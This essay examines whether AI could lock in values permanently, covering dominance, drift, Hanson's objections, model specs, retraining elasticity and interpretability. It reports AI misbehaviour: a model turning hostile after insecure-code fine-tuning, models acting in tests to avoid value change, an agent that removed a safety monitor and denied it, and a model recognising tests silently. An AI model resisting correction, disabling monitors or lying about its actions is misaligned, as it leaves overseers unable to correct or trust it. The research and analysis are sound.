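It is uncertain how many people would design successors that copy their own values exactly. If most did and a few left their creations free to develop, the result would depend on which minds gained more influence. Designed successors would make some values more durable, but they would lock in a whole civilisation's values only if the exceptions stayed few or weak.

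### Dominance or strong defence

An institution could keep its values from drifting and still lose a war, so Finnveden and colleagues assume that theirs starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. To keep that dominance, it would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it does not control. It might tolerate almost everything else, including free speech, since its AI staff would stay loyal whatever the public thought. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about computer security. If all the institution's systems had the same weakness, an attacker could exploit it everywhere at once.

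MacAskill describes an alternative in which nobody dominates but everybody can defend what they have. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, until new weapons removed it. MacAskill thinks the advantage could be permanent in space if a star system is much easier to hold than to capture. The first owners could then keep their systems indefinitely, whether they got them by arriving first or winning an auction.

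He also thinks this could happen soon after AI speeds up technological progress. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light might take only as much energy as the Sun puts out in minutes or hours. But the plan also requires self-building factories, which nobody has made.

Strong defence protects owners from each other, which would preserve the distribution of power. It does not stop owners from changing their minds, so their values would persist only if some other mechanism prevented that.

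### Does the risk of losing power fall fast enough?

A regime might not need all these technologies at the start if it could reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", using each secure period to gain another that is twice as long. Whether this leads to permanent power depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one period to the next.

| Period | Length in years | Chance of surviving so far, if the risk stays at 10% | Chance of surviving so far, if the risk starts at 10% and halves each time |
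|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 20 | 81% | 86% |
| 3 | 40 | 73% | 83% |
| 5 | 160 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 35% | 81% |

If the risk stays constant, the chance of survival keeps falling towards zero, but if the risk halves each decade, the chance levels off at about 81%. More than half of the total risk then falls in the first decade, so opponents would have their best chance at the beginning.

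Each period is twice as long as the last, so halving the risk per period means the yearly risk must fall to a quarter of its previous level each time, from about 1% in the first period to roughly one in 26 million in the tenth. Value lock-in has to last only millions of years, so a slower improvement could still be enough. If the risk per period fell from 10% to 5%, then 3.3%, then 2.5% and so on, the regime would have about a 70% chance of lasting more than a million years.

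Some risks may not fall however much a ruler learns. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying humanity's prospects this century. If that risk never changed, a civilisation would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But they expect natural disasters to threaten AI systems much less than people. The largest eruptions and asteroid impacts endanger people mainly because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. This is a good argument about dust, but a regime would face other dangers over a million years, and nobody can list them all.

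MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, because AGI may arrive within the time a present-day government could last. But his example assumes that each secure period provides the means to secure a longer one, which is the claim in dispute.

### Robin Hanson's objections

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argued that immortality does not make values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age either, but engineers find that it "rots". In the podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he says that engineers usually end up discarding old systems, and that half the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were not in it twenty years ago.

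Software is a better comparison than the companies. A firm changes partly because its staff and owners change, and it disappears because competitors take its customers, but the proposed institution would have permanent staff and no competitors. A program from 1990, however, may be perfectly preserved and still be useless because the computers and programs around it have changed. Error correction doesn't solve this problem. The institution would have to update its AI systems without altering their goals, or else stop the world around them from changing.

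Hanson also doubts that anyone can separate a mind's values from the rest of it. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he sees no reason for AI systems or emulations to drift at a very different natural rate from people, if they are made in our image. They would also live faster, so a digital society that went through a century of change every year would drift as far in ten years as a human one would in a thousand. But Hanson expects people to impose strong controls on digital minds, at least for a while. His forecast mainly concerns minds left to develop freely, while Finnveden and colleagues discuss an institution that spends heavily to prevent such development, so both could be right.

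Hanson also has doubts because of competition. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were potentially immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. Immortal AI systems with different values might do the same, and selection would then determine which values spread. Hanson thinks that MacAskill's argument requires one power to take over the world, and that only "foom" could produce this. In that scenario, a single AI rapidly improves itself until it is stronger than everyone else. Hanson has long been sceptical that this will happen.

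MacAskill replies, in effect, that a takeover need not be so sudden or involve a single AI. He expects progress to speed up, so that a small lead grows into a decisive one. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time then shrinks to one month and the gap stays at six months, the leader is 64 times as capable. This answers the claim that only "foom" would be enough, but the gap may not stay at six months. The country behind could steal the leader's models, join an alliance or attack before the lead became decisive.

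Hanson expects any civilisation from Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so he thinks the question is not whether values could last forever. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable society, but a billion years is more than long enough to count as value lock-in under their definition.

Hanson's warning that remedies could themselves cause lock-in is harder to answer. MacAskill would like humanity to reflect for centuries before committing to anything, and he accepts that this would require locking in some institutions to prevent worse ones. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to protect such a period could lock in values itself. If that power used AI systems to keep debate open, it could use the same systems to enforce the first conclusion reached.

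### How confident are the people who make this argument?

The argument needs several conditions to hold together, and its proponents are much more confident of some than of others.

| Condition | What its proponents say |
|---|---|
| The institution can store complex values without error | Finnveden and colleagues call this argument "solid" |
| Developers solve alignment | Somewhat less certain, but likely to be solvable given enough time and investment |
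| The institution controls drift | More likely than not, though they cannot rule out every source |
| One power dominates, or defence is strong | They call the argument that a dominant institution could stay dominant solid. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that such a power will arise in the decades after AGI |
| Someone wants lock-in and tries it | MacAskill thinks this fairly likely. Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody might want goals they could never revise |

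Finnveden and colleagues expect alignment to be easier when the goal is to preserve an institution's values than it is in general. The AI systems would need only human-level ability, their values would need only to be close to their makers' own, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. But this assumes that the institution gains power before badly aligned AI systems do. If developers fail at alignment, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than human politics is to carry on as before. A failure of alignment would therefore not necessarily prevent lock-in.

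They admit that the part of their argument about drift is weak. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that identifies and rules out every way an AI's values could change. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology to protect its values. They put at least a 20% chance on a trillion-year society being feasible.

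These judgements are mostly about what would be feasible, whereas a forecast needs the chance that all five conditions hold. If each had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 59%. At 70% each, it would be 17%. MacAskill summarises his 2025 essay in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, where he puts the chance that AI sets off an explosion of progress within ten years at over one in three. He is "not very confident" that the events he describes will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to be worth preparing for.

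## How fixed are the values of today's AI systems?

An AI that could enforce a constitution for a million years would have to be far more stable than anything developers sell today. Companies replace their leading models every few months and often rewrite the models' rules too. "The values of an AI system" can refer to the behaviour a model has learned, the developer's written description of the behaviour it wants, or the beliefs people form after years of asking the model for advice. Developers can now change a model's behaviour and written rules fairly easily, though not always in the way they intend. The evidence about users' beliefs is weaker, and accidental lock-in of those beliefs would be harder to notice.

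### How easily does further training change a model?

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. In alignment training, which uses far less data, developers reward the model for behaving as they want, for example when it refuses to help with a crime.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji and colleagues tested how well behaviour learned in alignment training survives further training. They trained models towards one behaviour and then on examples of the opposite. The first behaviour weakened rapidly until the model was close to its pre-training state, then changed much more slowly. The researchers call this elasticity, because the model moves back towards its earlier state. In their theory, further training disturbs what the model learned from each dataset in inverse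 proportion to the dataset's size. If pre-training used a thousand times as much text as alignment training, further training would disturb the aligned behaviour roughly a thousand times as much as what the model learned in pre-training. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pre-training data.

The model doesn't need to intend this kind of resistance, since it follows from the amounts of data. The theory depends on an assumption about how the text is distributed, and the team did not test elasticity throughout pre-training and alignment because of the cost. Still, the finding suggests that the values a developer adds at the end are shallow, and that someone with access to the model could remove them with a small dataset, while what the model learned from human writing is harder to remove.

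Further training can also change more than the developer wanted. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for. The retrained model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges more generally that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

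Some models have also acted, in tests, to avoid having their values changed. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that retraining will get harder as models become more competent and more aware of their situation, and that this difficulty will increase suddenly. To test this, it proposes that researchers take a series of models, find the least retraining that makes each one drop a refusal it has learned, and record how much its score on a reasoning test falls. If the hypothesis is right, then beyond some point reversing a preference will reduce the model's ability more and more.

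These are only predictions, and they don't fit well with the work on elasticity, in which larger models lost their aligned behaviour more readily. Both could be right if the preferences that harden come mainly from pre-training. Developers could then easily weaken the values they had added, but would struggle to remove unchosen values from pre-training.

### Rules that change every few months

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, in 2024. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced a revision that gave more weight to intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision on 18 August 2026, which clarified how models should relate to teenagers and removed advice written for older models. Ten weeks later,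 *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

OpenAI deliberately revises the document often. The document usually describes behaviour that OpenAI expects to achieve within three months, and OpenAI lists "revisability" as one of three standards for judging it.

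But counting revisions overstates how much has changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the August and October texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, which are OpenAI's firmest commitments, stayed the same, as did the chain of command, which tells a model whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI did remove sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious, which it described as guidance on style. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, and the removal shows that a developer can drop a value as easily as add one. The red lines and chain of command are not locked in, because OpenAI could still rewrite them at any time, but a document that was gradually becoming harder to change might look much the same at this stage.

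Anthropic also replaced its rules in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for its Claude models that explains why Claude should act in certain ways instead of listing separate principles. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. So these two leading developers do not seem to be converging on a single way of giving models values.

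Anthropic and OpenAI do agree about oversight. Anthropic's constitution generally puts not undermining appropriate human oversight ahead of Claude's other aims, because training may have left the model with flawed values. In its October revision, OpenAI added a section asking models to support correction and shutdown. A rule like this protects the developer's ability to change the other rules. It makes accidental lock-in less likely but leaves the choice of values with whoever controls the company.

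New rules have no effect on a model until it is trained on them. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec and is testing new training methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Part of the gap comes from the delay between writing rules and training on them, but the rest is harder to close because no training process can cover every situation that users will produce.

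### Could models slow the training of their successors?

The delay could grow if models do more to train the next generation, such as by writing examples or grading answers. A model that grades by its old habits could pass them on even though nobody wanted to keep them. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* predicts that hardened traits will be heritable in this way.

Suppose a company changes a rule, and each new model keeps 20% of its predecessor's tendency to follow the old one. After two generations, only 4% is left. If each model keeps 90%, almost half is left after seven generations, which would take more than two years with a new model every four months. This kind of inheritance slows a revision but doesn't prevent it, unless each model passes on nearly all of the tendency.

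People can also interrupt the process by grading some answers themselves or by discarding a model that fails. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many statements in the Spec as possible. These would help reveal an old habit the company was trying to remove, but not one that nobody had thought to test for. The October revision also tells models not to get around a restriction by delegating the task. That would presumably cover training a successor to ignore the restriction, but a model follows the instruction only if its own training worked.

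### When models learn from people who learn from models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how the beliefs of a model's users, whom a company cannot retrain, could become fixed without anyone intending it. A model learns opinions from what people write and how they rate its answers. It repeats those opinions to users, who become more confident in them, and the next version learns from these more confident users. Users treat the model's answers as independent evidence, and the model's training treats users' opinions the same way, although each partly repeats the other.

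In their mathematical version, one AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person takes a new and imperfect measurement and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, while the AI combines the estimates of all the people. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's confidence at face value. If there are N participants including the AI, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer when

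(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.08, the left side is 0.64, and the group eventually finds the true number. With both weights at 0.12, the left side is 1.44, and the group never finds it. New measurements add evidence at a steady rate, but above the threshold the loop multiplies everyone's confidence at each step, so later evidence soon makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues ran the model fifteen times with the left side at 0.9, and the group approached the truth every time. In another fifteen runs with the left side at 1.1, the group always approached a wrong answer.

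An AI with a billion users would pass the threshold very easily if the weights stayed the same as the group grew, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. If the AI averages its users, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the left side reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI's judgement more than their own. That may happen on technical subjects, but the condition is much stronger than it first appears from the formula.

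A wrong answer in this model may also be nearly right. Above the threshold, the group settles on a weighted average of the measurements, in which the early ones count most. If a hundred people make independent errors, most of them cancel. It is more worrying that the group stops learning, because later evidence could not correct first impressions that all leaned the same way. The formula also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users, both of which would weaken the feedback loop.

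Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model from OpenAI, played people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether a falling population is good for future generations. Another copy played a trusted authority that read all the opinions and gave everyone a summary. On all four topics, the opinions moved together towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the average opinion about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

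The extreme result is surprising, because a group that averages its opinions should end up near the middle. The model's bias may explain it, since all the participants were copies of one model and such a bias can determine what the copies agree on, as it did in the naming games. The researchers also told the copies how far to trust the authority and gave them no new facts. The simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement among copies of a language model, but it provides very little evidence about how people would respond.

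The most direct evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They scored the variety of concepts in users' messages from 0, if every concept was the same, to 1, if the concepts were unrelated. A score of 0.5 would mean that all the concepts in the messages fell on one branch of roughly 2,300. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

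On this measure, variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. If the loop exists, variety should start falling faster when a new version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. This happened at all three version changes the researchers could study. They also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for the person, the date, the language and other factors. All six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

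Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. People may have used a new version for different tasks, for example. The measure also records what people write about, not what they think. Two users arguing opposite sides of the abortion debate mention many of the same concepts, so variety could fall while disagreement grew. Laboratory experiments have found a loss of diversity in opinions more directly, but Qiu and colleagues regard such settings as unrepresentative of ordinary use. The loop is a plausible way for beliefs to narrow by accident, but nobody has yet shown that it is locking in anyone's values.

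### Can anyone check what a model values?

To change or preserve a model's values, a developer first has to know what they are, and asking the model is not enough. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

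Interpretability researchers therefore study the calculations inside a model. Anthropic's team long hoped to explain these calculations completely by breaking a network into parts that people could understand. This has proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team was prioritizing work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

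*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer methods, which translates a model's internal activity into words. One copy of the model is trained to describe a pattern of activity in ordinary language, and a second copy is trained to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone. An accurate reconstruction indicates that the description contains much of the information in the pattern. Anthropic used the method when testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so. This matters because a model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

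However, the training rewards a good reconstruction rather than directly rewarding a truthful description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Some of Anthropic's monitoring already relies on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Several popular techniques for interpreting AI systems give plausible explanations even for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish. If a technique would find sensible values in an untrained network, its results are poor evidence of the values in a trained one.

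Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic. He argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In an improved version of one well-known image model, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Even if he is right, someone would still have to use billions of understandable parts to work out what a model would do if it controlled an army.

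The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe has to know that its AI systems still share its goals. Nobody can verify that today, which limits what a would-be ruler could do with present methods. But the inability to verify a model's goals would also make it hard for anyone else to discover that a developer had secretly made a model loyal to one person. Better interpretability would therefore help a regime preserve its values, but would also help its opponents expose the attempt before it succeeded.

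### Who gains from easy retraining?

Easy retraining makes it less likely that an AI's values will become fixed by accident. Each typist had to relearn the keyboard to switch layouts, whereas a developer can train one model and send copies to all its customers. If the first version behaves badly, its popularity doesn't prevent the developer from correcting the next one.

A government that wants to impose an ideology benefits from the same saving. Giving a million officials a week of instruction each takes about 19,000 years of working time, and some will remain unconvinced. If AI systems did the same jobs, the government would train one model and copy it, and training would cost nearly the same for a million copies as for one.

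A group that retrained a model to change its values could not rely on the result to last, because a rival who obtained the model could retrain it just as cheaply. Resets and error correction would keep the approved version intact but would not stop someone with authority over the system from approving a different one. Anyone who wanted to make a model's values permanent would have to control who can train powerful models, and keep that control through every change of leadership. Developers who let the public download a model have already given up control over who retrains that version.
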